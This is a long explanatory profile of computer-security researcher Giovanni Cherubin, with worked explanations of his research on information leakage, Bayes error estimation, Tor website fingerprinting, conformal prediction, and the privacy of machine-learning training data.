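# Giovanni Cherubin: his career and research from Royal Holloway to Microsoft

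## Career, present role and the question behind the early work

Giovanni Cherubin is a researcher in machine learning and computer security who joined Microsoft in 2022. His early work measured how much a system reveals about its secrets to someone who can see only its outputs. He then studied the privacy of the data used to train machine-learning models and, more recently, the security of applications built on language models.

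### Posts and present role

Cherubin took his PhD at Royal Holloway, University of London, under Alex Gammerman. His thesis, *Black-box Security* (2019), is about using machine learning to measure leakage, and the university dates the award to 1 May 2019. The UK government and its research council for engineering and the physical sciences supported him through Royal Holloway's Centre for Doctoral Training in Cyber Security, as he acknowledged in *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), a paper on web privacy from his student years. According to *Giovanni Cherubin*, his undated Microsoft staff profile, he was also a research visitor during his PhD at Cornell Tech in New York, at HP Labs, and at the École polytechnique site of INRIA, the French national institute for computer science.

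According to the same profile, he was a postdoctoral fellow at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, from 2018 to 2020, starting at least four months before he formally held the degree. His first paper had appeared in 2015, so the award date is a poor guide to when he did the early work. In February 2019, Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi released *F-BLEAU* (2019), a paper and software tool for estimating leakage, which already gave EPFL as Cherubin's address. The project had started as a research visit and is named after a climbing trip to Fontainebleau that the group never made. After EPFL he was a research fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, in 2020–21, and then moved to Microsoft.

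Cherubin's undated Microsoft staff profile gives his title as Senior Researcher. *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025), a paper on chatbots that answer questions from a company's documents, lists both authors' affiliation as the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC). According to Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025), the centre investigates reports of security flaws in the company's products and services, coordinates their disclosure, and releases security updates, for most products on the second Tuesday of each month. It also handles risks specific to AI and, according to Microsoft's *Who We Are*, is defining industry standards for classifying AI vulnerabilities.

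Cherubin's co-authors changed with his posts, according to *Giovanni Cherubin*, his page in the dblp computer science bibliography. Gammerman, who supervised his thesis, also co-wrote the 2015 paper on the traffic of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis, then at the University of Athens, and Catuscia Palamidessi, at INRIA, worked with him on *F-BLEAU* and on a later measure of security. Carmela Troncoso worked with them on the later measure and co-wrote two of his 2022 papers, on web traffic and on the privacy of training data. At Microsoft his most regular co-author has been Andrew Paverd, who joined the company in November 2018 and is a principal research manager at MSRC, according to Microsoft's *Andrew Paverd*. Boris Köpf, Shruti Tople and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin also co-wrote the privacy papers of 2023 and 2024. Microsoft lists Zanella-Béguelin in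 its Confidential AI team.

### Information leakage and the black-box setting

In the early papers on leakage, a system takes in a secret and produces an output that an outsider can see. The secret might be the web page that someone loads over an encrypted connection, and the output might be the number and timing of the packets, which encryption often fails to hide. Information leakage is what an observer can learn about the secret from the output.

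Cherubin and colleagues describe a system by two sets of numbers, the priors and the channel matrix. The priors are the probabilities of the secrets before anyone sees an output. The channel matrix is a table with a row for each secret, which lists the probability of every output given that secret. If all the rows are identical, the output doesn't depend on the secret, so the system leaks nothing. The more the rows differ, the more an observer can learn about the secret from the output.

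An analyst who has the whole table can calculate the leakage directly, which is the white-box approach. The people who want to secure a system usually have access to its internals, but the program may be too large or complex for the calculation, or its behaviour may depend on factors that nobody has identified. They can instead treat the system as a black box, running it many times on known secrets, recording what comes out, and estimating the leakage from these pairs of secrets and outputs alone. "Black-box" refers to the analyst's method and doesn't imply that the attacker is ignorant of the system. In the web-traffic work, the attacker generally knows which defence the victim is using.

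### A guesser who cannot be beaten

A small invented case shows what there is to estimate. Suppose that a server checks whether a name is on a private list, and that an outsider can time its reply. Half of the names that people submit are on the list. When a name is on the list, the reply is slow 80 per cent of the time; when it is not, the reply is slow 30 per cent of the time. The secret has two values, and the delay is a noisy hint. Multiplying each of these rates by one half gives the probability of every combination:

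| Reply | Name on the list | Name not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Fast | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The outsider sees one reply and has to guess. After a slow reply, the better guess is "on the list", which adds 0.15 to the probability of error, while "not on the list" would add 0.40. After a fast reply, the better guess is "not on the list", which adds 0.10. The total probability of error is 0.25.

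No other strategy does better than following the hint. There are only four fixed rules for turning a slow or fast reply into a guess. Always answering "on the list" is wrong half the time, as is always answering "not on the list". Reading the hint backwards is wrong 75 per cent of the time. Choosing among these rules at random gives an average of their error rates, which cannot be lower than the smallest. A faster computer does not help either, because the two kinds of name sometimes produce exactly the same reply.

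This minimum is the Bayes error (or Bayes risk): the lowest error rate that any attacker or classifier could reach on a given guessing problem. In the notation of Cherubin and colleagues, with π(s) for the prior of secret s and P(o | s) for the probability of output o given that secret, it is

R* = 1 − Σₒ maxₛ P(o | s) π(s).

The formula adds up the probability of each output occurring with its most likely secret, then subtracts the total from 1. For the server, R* = 1 − (0.40 + 0.35) = 0.25.

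The same idea applies when the output is a continuous quantity. Cherubin illustrates it with the total time each of two web pages takes to load. Each page has a distribution of load times, and the two distributions overlap. The best guesser names the page more likely to produce the observed time, and the Bayes error comes from the overlap, where either page could have produced it.

An error rate means little without a baseline. An attacker who is wrong half the time has learned nothing if there are two equally likely secrets, but has done very well if there are a hundred, because blind guessing would then be wrong 99 per cent of the time. The natural baseline is the error of someone who knows the priors, sees no output and always guesses the most likely secret. That error is 1 − maxₛ π(s), or 0.5 for the server. One standard measure, min-entropy leakage, expresses the comparison in bits.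 It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's success rate with the output to the success rate without it. Here success rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the leakage is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits.

Min-entropy leakage depends on the priors. If the server behaves as before but only one submitted name in ten is on the list, a slow reply raises the chance that the name is on the list from 10 per cent to about 23 per cent, still well below 50 per cent. The best guess is therefore "not on the list" whatever the delay, and it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a blind guess. Min-entropy leakage is zero, even though the delay carries some information. Under mutual information, an older measure from communication theory, the leakage is about 0.07 bits. Cherubin and colleagues, following the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, associate mutual information with an attacker who may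 keep guessing indefinitely, and the Bayes error with one who has a single try, which they considered the more realistic threat. In the 2017 paper Cherubin assumed that all web pages were equally likely, a cautious choice because uniform priors make the defence look weakest relative to blind guessing.

Electronic passports are a real case with a two-valued secret, which is whether a passport took part in an earlier exchange. Some European passports used to check an incoming message first for authenticity and then for whether it was a replay. A stranger who had recorded a genuine exchange could play it back to a passport and time the answer. The passport from the original exchange answered after a different delay from any other, so the stranger could track its holder. A proposed repair padded the response times. Cherubin and colleagues estimated the Bayes error on four sets of padded timings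 and obtained values from 0.350 to 0.490, compared with 0.5 for blind guessing. At 0.350, an attacker would still guess correctly about 65 per cent of the time, so the padding had not closed the leak. The value of 0.490 is much weaker evidence of a leak. The data held only about a thousand examples and the method gives no confidence interval, so a gap of one percentage point could easily be chance.

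### Why a bound on every attacker is worth having

If the server's owner had tested it against one attacker who ignored the delay, the attacker would have been wrong half the time, and the owner might have concluded that the server leaked nothing. An attacker who read the delay backwards would have been wrong even more often, making the server look safer still. Both would have failed because of their methods, even though the delay leaked information. A successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is secure, because someone else might succeed with a better method. The Bayes error settles the question because it is the lowest error rate any method could achieve, including methods nobody has invented.

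Cherubin's 2017 work concerned website fingerprinting, the practice of guessing which page a user visits from the pattern of encrypted traffic. It threatens users of Tor, a network that people use to browse anonymously. Researchers had proposed many defences and had mostly judged them by running the best attacks of the day against them. Cherubin describes the result as an arms race that had lasted more than a decade. One defence, BuFLO, sends packets of a fixed size at a fixed rate for at least a fixed time. Its designers offered it as a proof of concept that was very secure but too wasteful to use. Later attacks worried other researchers enough that they reconsidered it for real networks. A lower bound on every attacker's error would let a designer judge a defence without waiting for the next attack.

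The bound covers every attacker who sees the same output, but it can fail against one who sees more. If the outsider in the first version of the server example could submit the same name three times, and the delays were independent, the Bayes error would drop from 25 to 16 per cent. An analyst who had measured only single replies would have had the correct error for one reply but underestimated the risk from repeated submissions.

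Website fingerprinting raises a version of this problem. Attackers usually first reduce raw traffic to features, such as the number of incoming packets or the total loading time. Cherubin's bound holds for a chosen set of features, whatever classifier the attacker applies to them, but it does not cover an attacker who devises better features. In principle, a bound computed on the raw traffic would hold for all features, because no way of summarising data can lower its Bayes error. When Cherubin tried this, he found that raw traffic is so noisy and varied that the estimate converges too slowly to be useful. He argued that dependence on features was tolerable for the time being, since the feature sets in newer attacks had barely improved on those of 2014. That is a reasonable working assumption, but it rests on observations of recent attacks, the kind of evidence that the bound was meant to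 replace.

The server's Bayes error took two lines of arithmetic because the rates of 80 and 30 per cent were given. In the black-box setting, the analyst has only a finite list of secrets and outputs and must estimate the error from it. Cherubin's 2017 guarantee assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, and it holds only as the number of examples approaches infinity. Without further assumptions, nobody can prove how quickly an estimate approaches the true value. He therefore had to check by experiment that his estimated bounds stayed below the error of real attacks and were levelling off as the data grew.

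## Measuring what systems leak, and the limits of prediction, to 2022

Cherubin's doctoral thesis, in information security and machine learning, is titled *Black-box Security: Measuring Black-box Information Leakage via Machine Learning*. He signed its declaration of authorship in October 2018. Its keywords include traffic analysis and side channels, which are unintended outputs such as timings. To measure leakage, a paper he wrote alone in 2017 gives a lower bound on the attacker's error, while *F-BLEAU*, from the same period, estimates the Bayes error itself.

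### A floor under the attacker's error

The 2017 paper relies on the nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. The classifier stores labelled examples and gives each new example the label of the closest stored one. In website fingerprinting, each example is a page load and its label is the page.

With unlimited data, the error of this classifier cannot be far above the Bayes error, because the closest stored example is practically identical to the new one and its label is like a second, independent draw from the same odds. In the example of the server that checks names against a private list, 73 per cent of slow replies come from names on the list. The best guesser always answers "on the list" after a slow reply and is wrong 27 per cent of the time. The nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of an earlier slow reply, so it is wrong when the two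 labels differ, which happens 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 of the time, or about 40 per cent. Over slow and fast replies together, its error is 0.374, against a Bayes error of 0.25.

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 how large this gap can be. With L possible labels, and as the number of examples approaches infinity, the nearest-neighbour error R_NN satisfies

R* ≤ R_NN ≤ R* (2 − (L/(L−1)) R*).

An analyst can measure R_NN but not R*, so Cherubin used the inequality in reverse. Solving the right-hand side as a quadratic in R* gives

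R* ≥ ((L−1)/L) (1 − √(1 − (L/(L−1)) R_NN)).

For the server, L = 2 and R_NN = 0.374, so the bound is 0.249, just under the true value. If there are 100 pages and the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong half the time, (L/(L−1)) R_NN is 0.505, the square root of 1 − 0.505 is about 0.704, and the bound is 0.99 × (1 − 0.704), or about 0.29. Any attacker who uses the same features will then name the wrong page at least 29 per cent of the time, whichever classifier they train.

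Cherubin applied the bound to five defences, using a public dataset for which other researchers had loaded each of 100 pages 90 times over Tor. Random guessing would be wrong 99 per cent of the time.

| Defence | Method | Lower bound on error | Extra packets | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain Tor) | Shuffles the order of page requests | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Decoy Pages | Loads a random second page in the background | 42.6% | 134% | 59% |
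| WTF-PAD | Adds dummy packets to disguise bursts and gaps | 48.6% | 247% | 0% |
| BuFLO | Sends fixed-size packets at a fixed rate | 56.9% | 110% | 79% |
| CS-BuFLO | Adapts BuFLO's rate to the network | 61.9% | 67% | 576% |
| Tamaraw | Uses a fixed rate for each direction and pads the packet totals | 69.0% | 258% | 341% |

Plain Tor gave almost no protection. A bound of 6.2 per cent corresponds to a nearest-neighbour error of about 12 per cent, so even this simple attack would have identified the right page about 88 times in 100. Tamaraw protected best, but pages took more than four times as long to load.

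The ranking changed when the attacker watched for only one page and blind guessing was wrong half the time. The average bounds were then 14.7 per cent for Decoy Pages, 14.4 for BuFLO and 12.7 for Tamaraw. Cherubin suggested that Decoy Pages, which is easy to build, could be a safe choice for protecting individual pages. That is generous to Decoy Pages, because the results varied between pages by much more than these averages differ, and no defence could guarantee an error above 2.9 per cent for its worst-protected page.

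Such calculations can be wrong. Xiang Cai and colleagues had earlier counted how many pages produce identical traffic under a defence, and their method gave a minimum error of 91 per cent against Tamaraw. An existing attack had an error of 86.6 per cent on the same data, so the bound was wrong.

Cherubin's bound could fail too, because Cover and Hart's inequality holds only as the number of examples approaches infinity. With few examples, the nearest neighbour may be unlike the new page load. This tends to raise both R_NN and the computed bound, making a defence look stronger than it is. His experimental check, with 900 to 7,200 page loads as training data, found no such failure, though that does not prove the bound is valid.

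His view that features had barely improved since 2014 was roughly right for most of the defences. But against WTF-PAD, the bound fell from 60.2 per cent with the 2014 features to 48.6 per cent with the newest, so a designer relying on the older figure would have overrated that defence by almost twelve percentage points.

### Estimating the Bayes error with F-BLEAU

In the example with 100 pages, the true Bayes error could lie anywhere between 0.29 and 0.5. *F-BLEAU* aims to close that gap. Earlier tools, including leakiEst, counted how often each output followed each secret and used the frequencies to fill in the channel matrix.

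Counting works if every output turns up often enough. For an output that never appeared in the data, the analyst can only guess blindly. Cherubin and colleagues give a rough formula for the effect on the estimate, assuming all outputs are equally likely. With 10,000 possible outputs and 10,000 examples, about 37 per cent of the outputs will not have appeared. If the Bayes error is 0.10 and blind guessing is wrong 99 per cent of the time, the estimate is about 0.63 × 0.10 + 0.37 × 0.99, or 0.43, so the system looks much safer than it is. When the output is continuous, such as an exact time, counting doesn't work because the same value may never occur twice.

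A nearest-neighbour estimate can use outputs close to the one being examined. If replies of 1.002 seconds usually come from one secret, a reply of 1.003 seconds probably does too. In a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, where noise moved each output a short distance, counting needed 35,016 examples to come within 5 per cent of the true Bayes error, while the nearest-neighbour estimate needed 333. With heavier noise, the two methods needed almost the same number of examples, 152,904 for counting and 152,698 for nearest-neighbour.

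With continuous outputs, the error from using a single neighbour can settle at nearly twice the Bayes error. A majority vote among the k nearest examples fixes this if k grows with the number of examples, but more slowly. Cherubin and colleagues set k to the logarithm of the number of examples. Under mild conditions, the error of this rule approaches the Bayes error whatever the distribution of the data, a property known as universal consistency. In the simulation with heavier noise, voting reduced the number of examples needed to 68,058.

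Universal consistency doesn't guarantee speed, and no method learns quickly on every system. David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem shows that, averaged over all possible distributions, any two learning rules make the same error on outputs missing from the training data, even if one rule guesses at random. Nearest-neighbour methods do well on real systems because similar outputs often come from the same secret. Cherubin and colleagues designed a system on which these methods would do badly, with two secrets and 10,000 outputs arranged so that adjacent outputs always belonged to different secrets. Counting came close to the true value after about 23,000 examples, the single-nearest-neighbour method after 30,000 and the vote among neighbours after 62,000.

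F-BLEAU therefore computes all three estimates and selects the one that converges fastest. Since no classifier can have an error below the Bayes error, the lowest of the three estimates should be closest to it, apart from sampling noise. The tool is open source, and a fellowship from EcoCloud, a research centre at EPFL, supported Cherubin's work on it, according to EcoCloud's *Black box estimation of the Bayes risk using ML methods* (2020).

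The comparison with leakiEst used two real datasets. On the padded passport timings, leakiEst found evidence of a leak in only two of the four sets. F-BLEAU's estimates for the other two, 0.462 and 0.490, were below the error of blind guessing. This is weak evidence that F-BLEAU is the better detector, because leakiEst reports a leak only at 95 per cent confidence and F-BLEAU applies no such test.

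The second comparison is stronger because the right answers were known. It used check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, in a three-kilometre square of San Francisco divided into 400 cells. The secret was the user's cell, and a privacy mechanism reported a noisy location chosen from 115,600 smaller cells. The table gives the min-entropy leakage in bits.

| Noise | True leakage | F-BLEAU | leakiEst |
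|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1.988 | 1.862 | 2.585 |
| Medium | 2.638 | 2.591 | 2.859 |
| Light | 2.996 | 2.983 | 3.105 |

F-BLEAU's estimates were closer every time. leakiEst overstated the leakage, probably because a reported location that occurs only once in the data appears to identify its cell with certainty. leakiEst's separate test for leaks found none and produced a warning that the sample was too small. The two tools were about equally accurate on another mechanism, which produced only 19 different locations in 100,000 samples at its heaviest noise setting. Nearest neighbours also brought little benefit in a timing test of a simulated cryptographic circuit, where 4,096 possible keys produced only 541 different running times. The gain is thus largely confined to systems with many possible outputs. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) later extended black-box estimation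 to a wider family of leakage measures that includes min-entropy leakage.

### Conformal prediction and its computing cost

Cherubin also worked on conformal prediction, which his supervisor Gammerman had helped to create. His 2015 paper on botnet traffic used it to group similar traffic. A conformal predictor uses an ordinary learning algorithm to produce a set of labels instead of a single one. The user chooses an error rate, say 5 per cent, and the set will miss the true label no more often than that. Unlike the fingerprinting bound, this guarantee holds for any number of examples. It requires only that the examples be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

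The method gives each example a score for how strange it looks beside the others. One such score divides the distance to the nearest example with the same label by the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so a high score suggests that the label is wrong. Suppose that there are 19 page loads labelled "news" or "video", and a new one arrives. The predictor tentatively labels it "news" and computes 20 scores, one for each page load. The 19 old ones are

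0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.1,

and the new page load scores 1.2. Three of the old scores are at least that high. The p-value is the number of such scores plus one, divided by the total number of scores, which gives (3 + 1)/20 = 0.20.

The predictor then tries "video" and recomputes all the scores. If the new page load has the highest score of the 20, the p-value is (0 + 1)/20 = 0.05. The prediction contains every label whose p-value exceeds the chosen error rate, so at an error rate of 5 per cent it contains only "news".

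When the tentative label is the true one, the new example is the same kind of example as the other 19, so its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 ranks. The predictor rejects the true label only if that score alone ranks highest, and the chance of that is at most one in 20. A poor learning algorithm doesn't break this guarantee, but it makes the sets larger and less useful, as does a shortage of data. With 20 scores, no p-value can be below 0.05, so a user who asked for a 1 per cent error rate would always get both labels back.

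The drawback is computing time, because for each new example and each possible label, the predictor must score every training example with that training example left out. With a nearest-neighbour score, the computing time for one prediction grows with the square of the number of training examples. A common shortcut trains on part of the data and computes the scores on the rest. This is much faster but usually gives less precise predictions.

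In *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (2021), Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Jaggi found a way to avoid most of the repeated work without changing the answer. In the simplest case, an example's score is the sum of its distances to its k nearest neighbours with the same label. The program computes these sums once, before any new example arrives. A new example can change an old sum only if it is closer than the current k-th neighbour. The program then subtracts that neighbour's distance and adds the new one. The work per prediction therefore grows in proportion to the number of training examples instead of its square. The same idea applies to any learning method that can add one example and remove another with little computation, which is called incremental and decremental learning.

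With 100,000 training examples, the time for one nearest-neighbour prediction fell from roughly two hours to 0.63 seconds. A batch of 20,000 predictions would have taken years, but now took 3.3 hours after 2.2 hours of preparation. A prediction with one type of support vector machine, another standard classifier, had taken more than a day. The paper gives the new time as 0.21 seconds in one passage and 6.68 seconds in another. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, gained much less. One prediction from about 46,000 examples still took 43 hours, down from 82.

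The shortcut remained faster, so the full method is worth using only if it predicts better. Cherubin and colleagues compared the two on a standard set of handwritten digits, using the p-values each assigned to labels other than the leading one, where lower is better. The full method did better with all four scores they tested. For nearest neighbours the difference was tiny, 0.00066 against 0.00098, and many users would accept it to save hours of computing. For a score based on estimated densities the difference was substantial, 0.045 against 0.168.

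### Fingerprinting on genuine Tor traffic

Cherubin returned to website fingerprinting with Rob Jansen of the US Naval Research Laboratory and Carmela Troncoso of EPFL. The earlier attacks and bounds relied on laboratory data, in which an automated browser loaded a fixed list of pages, usually home pages, one at a time. Real users open several tabs, follow links and use different browsers, and sites keep changing. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) reported the first evaluation that used genuine Tor traffic with known destinations.

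Tor sends traffic through three volunteer-run relays. The entry relay can see who the user is but not where the traffic is going, while the exit relay can see the website's domain but not the user. An attacker at the entry therefore has no labelled examples from real users. The paper's attacker gets round this by also running an exit relay, training a model there to recognise visits to each site, and applying it at the entry. The attack adapts an existing one, Triplet Fingerprinting, in which a neural network turns each visit into a list of numbers. The model keeps an average list for each site, matches a new visit to the closest average, and updates the averages as more visits arrive.

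In one week of July 2020, their exit relay recorded 3.9 million visits to 671,149 websites. Accuracy was above 95 per cent when the attacker monitored five popular sites, below 80 per cent for 25 sites, and no higher than about 60 per cent for 100. They concluded that the attack is probably impractical against more than a small set of sites.

These figures come from tests at the exit, where the destination was already known and the users were anonymous. To find out what would be lost at the entry, the authors made their own automated visits to monitored sites only, through both relays.

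| Monitored sites | Accuracy when tested at the exit | Accuracy when tested at the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.2% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 76.2% | 65.1% |
| 750 | 52.2% | 34.1% |

Average accuracy can also mislead. When the authors monitored sites of widely varying popularity, accuracy was around 60 per cent, yet the attacker missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sites that appeared. One heavily visited site that was very easy to recognise had raised the average. It may have been the Tor Browser checking for updates, but the authors could not check because of their privacy precautions.

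Training data made a large difference. In a separate test in April 2021, the attacker only had to decide whether a visit was to any of five monitored sites. A model trained on automated visits had an average precision of 0.03, and one trained on genuine traffic had 0.52. Average precision is close to 1 when an attacker finds most of the monitored visits with few false alarms. The second score was the best among ten random sets of five sites, so monitoring only a few sites did not guarantee success.

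The experiment could have exposed Tor users, so Cherubin and his colleagues gave up some realism to prevent that. At the entry relay, they classified only visits from their own automated browser, never real users' traffic. At the exit, they replaced each domain with a code that nobody could reverse without a secret key, and later destroyed the key. They updated the averages within seconds and kept no recordings of individual visits. They consulted the Tor Research Safety Board, whose reviewers judged the risk "small", and deleted the trained models at the end, so nobody can reproduce the results exactly. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award from USENIX, the association that ran the conference, and tied for second prize in the 2022 Internet Defense Prize.

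The study's pessimism about large-scale attacks is based on one attack trained in one way, so Cherubin's own 2017 objection to judging security by the attacks known at the time applies to it. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, later produced a dataset of real Tor traffic for such research. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, argued that training at the exit handicaps the attack unnecessarily. Only the domain is visible at an exit relay, so the model has to treat all of a site's pages as one class, even though their traffic differs.

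Shadbeh and colleagues instead trained their attacks at the entry relay, on a mix of their own automated visits to the monitored pages and real, unlabelled background traffic. Their best attack detected 92 per cent of the monitored visits, and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. This is good evidence that the 2022 study underestimated what an attacker can do against real background traffic. But the monitored visits in the test were also automated, and probably more uniform than real users' visits. They made up about 9 per cent of all visits. If only one visit in a thousand were to a monitored page and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, as few as 18 per cent of alarms could be correct.

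## The privacy of training data, 2022 to 2024

A trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, depend on the records in the training data, so anyone who obtains the model may learn something about those records. In their papers on privacy, Cherubin and his co-authors treated a training record as the secret and the model as the output.

### Recovering a missing record

Cherubin began this work at the Alan Turing Institute, with Borja Balle and Jamie Hayes of DeepMind. Their 2022 paper, *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studies an attacker who knows every training record but one and tries to recover the missing one. The attacker also has the model's weights and knows how the developer trained it.

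An attacker who knows all but one of a simple model's training records can recover the missing one with algebra. If the model were just the average of ten salaries, someone who knew nine of them could multiply the average by ten and subtract the nine to get the tenth. Logistic regression, a standard method of classification, is vulnerable in a similar way. Each record has a gradient, which describes how it would change the model's weights, and training ends at the weights where the gradients of all the records sum to zero. The attacker adds up the gradients of the known records, and the missing record's gradient must offset that total. Solving the resulting equations gives the record exactly, whether or not the model has overfitted its training data.

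Neural networks have no such solution, so the attacker learns from examples how to invert the training. They take a collection of other images, add one at a time to the known records, and train a separate model each time. They train another network to reconstruct the added image from a model's weights. Finally, they give this network the weights of the model under attack.

Balle and his co-authors tested the attack on 1,000 hidden images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They counted a reconstruction as successful if it was closer to the hidden image than any image the attacker already had. The table gives the average squared difference between pixels, so a lower value means a closer reconstruction.

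| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Attack under the standard settings | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attacker sees the model's output scores but not its weights | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attacker does not know the weights at the start of training | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack worked well only when the attacker knew the random weights from which training had started. Training 5 million models on MNIST from different starting points did not remove this limitation. A real attacker might know the starting weights if the developer had adapted a public model or published code with a fixed random seed. The models were also small, with at most about 100,000 weights, and those for CIFAR-10 classified only about 40 per cent of images correctly under the standard settings. The results are strong evidence that ordinary image classifiers can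 store a recoverable copy of a single training image, though they do little to show that an outsider could extract one.

The authors called their attacker "powerful, albeit unrealistic". Few real attackers would know 9,999 records out of 10,000 and lack only the last. Researchers assume such an attacker because a protection that defeats it also defeats anyone who knows less. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) proves this briefly by noting that an attacker who sees only the output is equivalent to an informed attacker who ignores the known records. The reasoning does not work in reverse, so an informed attacker's success is little guide to the danger from attackers who know less. Researchers have nevertheless kept the assumption, and the attacker in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) even watches the weights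 change during training.

### What differential privacy prevents

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output of a computation. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible outputs. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

A small ε means that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model if one record had been replaced with another. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually obtain the guarantee with DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise.

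When Balle and colleagues trained their MNIST models with this kind of clipping and noise, the attack failed even at a large ε, and the models lost almost no accuracy. Under strong privacy the attack still produced convincing digits, but the wrong ones. Since a better attack might have succeeded, they also proved a limit that holds for every informed attacker. Let κ be the chance that someone who has not seen the model makes a good enough reconstruction. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, seeing the model can raise that chance to at most κe^ε. They proved similar limits for the relaxed forms of differential privacy that DP-SGD provides.

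Suppose that the missing record is equally likely to be any of a million possibilities, and that ε is 5. Since e⁵ is about 148, the attacker has at most a 0.015 per cent chance of recovering the record. With the same ε, an attacker choosing between two equally likely records could be right up to 99.3 per cent of the time. A value of ε that is too high to hide whether a known person's record was in the data can therefore still prevent anyone from reconstructing an unknown record.

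The paper also shows that if a record has d dimensions and the attacker knows almost nothing about it, reconstruction fails as long as ε grows more slowly than d. In *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, Cairney-Leeming (2026) later measured the privacy budget with a related parameter, ρ, and found that reconstruction changes from impossible to practical when ρ is around d. If the data vary in only s directions, the change comes when ρ is around s. An image with thousands of pixels may vary in far fewer directions, so a budget that looks safe based on the pixel count could still allow reconstruction.

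Another weakness is that κ depends on the most predictable record. If one per cent of the records were blank forms, κ would be at least 0.01, and at ε = 5 the limit would exceed 1 and rule out nothing. An attacker could then recover a rare, detailed record without contradicting the theorem. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) avoids the problem by using the particular attack's prior chance of success. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025), Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, including Balle and Hayes, judged existing conversions from privacy parameters to concrete risks too pessimistic and inconsistent with one another. Their replacement has the same form for all three risks in the title and lets the user choose the baseline.

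### Threats written as games

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. This can be harmful in itself: if a hospital trained a model on patients with an infectious disease, membership reveals a diagnosis. Researchers had defined the threat in many slightly different ways. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), collected these definitions and wrote them as games between a challenger, who trains the model, and an adversary, who attacks it. The basic game, due to Samuel Yeom and colleagues, runs as follows:

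1. The challenger draws a training set of n records from a population.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
4. The challenger trains a model on the training set.
5. The adversary receives the model and the chosen record, and knows the training method, the population and n.
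6. The adversary guesses how the coin landed.

An adversary who guesses blindly wins half the time. The adversary's advantage is twice the probability of winning, minus one, so winning 60 per cent of the time gives an advantage of 0.2.

Small changes to the rules can spoil the measurement. For example, some researchers drew the fresh record in step 3 only from records outside the training set. Suppose half the population consists of identical copies of one record. A large training set will almost certainly contain that record, so the record will almost never appear on tails. An adversary who answers "heads" whenever the record appears, and "tails" otherwise, wins about 75 per cent of the time without looking at the model.

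Writing threats as games also lets researchers prove how the threats are related. In the game for differential privacy, the adversary chooses two datasets that differ in one record and must tell which one the challenger used to train the model. Salem and colleagues proved that an adversary with a successful membership attack can use it to gain the same advantage in this game. The adversary draws the datasets at random from the population, runs the membership attack on the trained model and one of the two differing records, and copies its answer. A training method that resists attack in the differential-privacy game therefore also resists membership inference.

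They also proved that resistance to the basic membership game does not imply resistance to reconstruction. As a toy illustration, suppose every record is a random number from 0 to 99 and the "model" is the last two digits of their sum. An adversary who knows only the population learns nothing about whether a particular number was included, because the other numbers hide it completely. An adversary who knows all the numbers but one can recover the last by subtraction. The two games differ in what the adversary knows, and the comparison changes when both adversaries know the other records.

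### Bayes security

Advantage in these games assumes a fair coin, but real secrets are rarely equally likely. In *Bayes Security* (2020, presented at a conference in 2023), Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues proposed a measure that does not depend on how likely each secret is. They divided the Bayes error by the error of guessing without the output, which gives 1 if the output is useless to the attacker and 0 if the attacker is always right. Their measure, Bayes security or β*, is the smallest value of this ratio over all possible priors.

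In the two-secret example of the server that checks names against a private list, the ratio is 0.25/0.50, or 0.5, when half the submitted names are on the list. When only one name in ten is on it, the ratio is 1, which makes the server look perfectly safe. Bayes security is 0.5 in both cases because it is the ratio under the worst prior.

Searching every prior would be impractical, but the authors proved that the worst one splits its weight equally between the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart. For those two secrets, β* equals 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. The server's slow-reply rates are 80 and 30 per cent, so β* = 1 − (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5.

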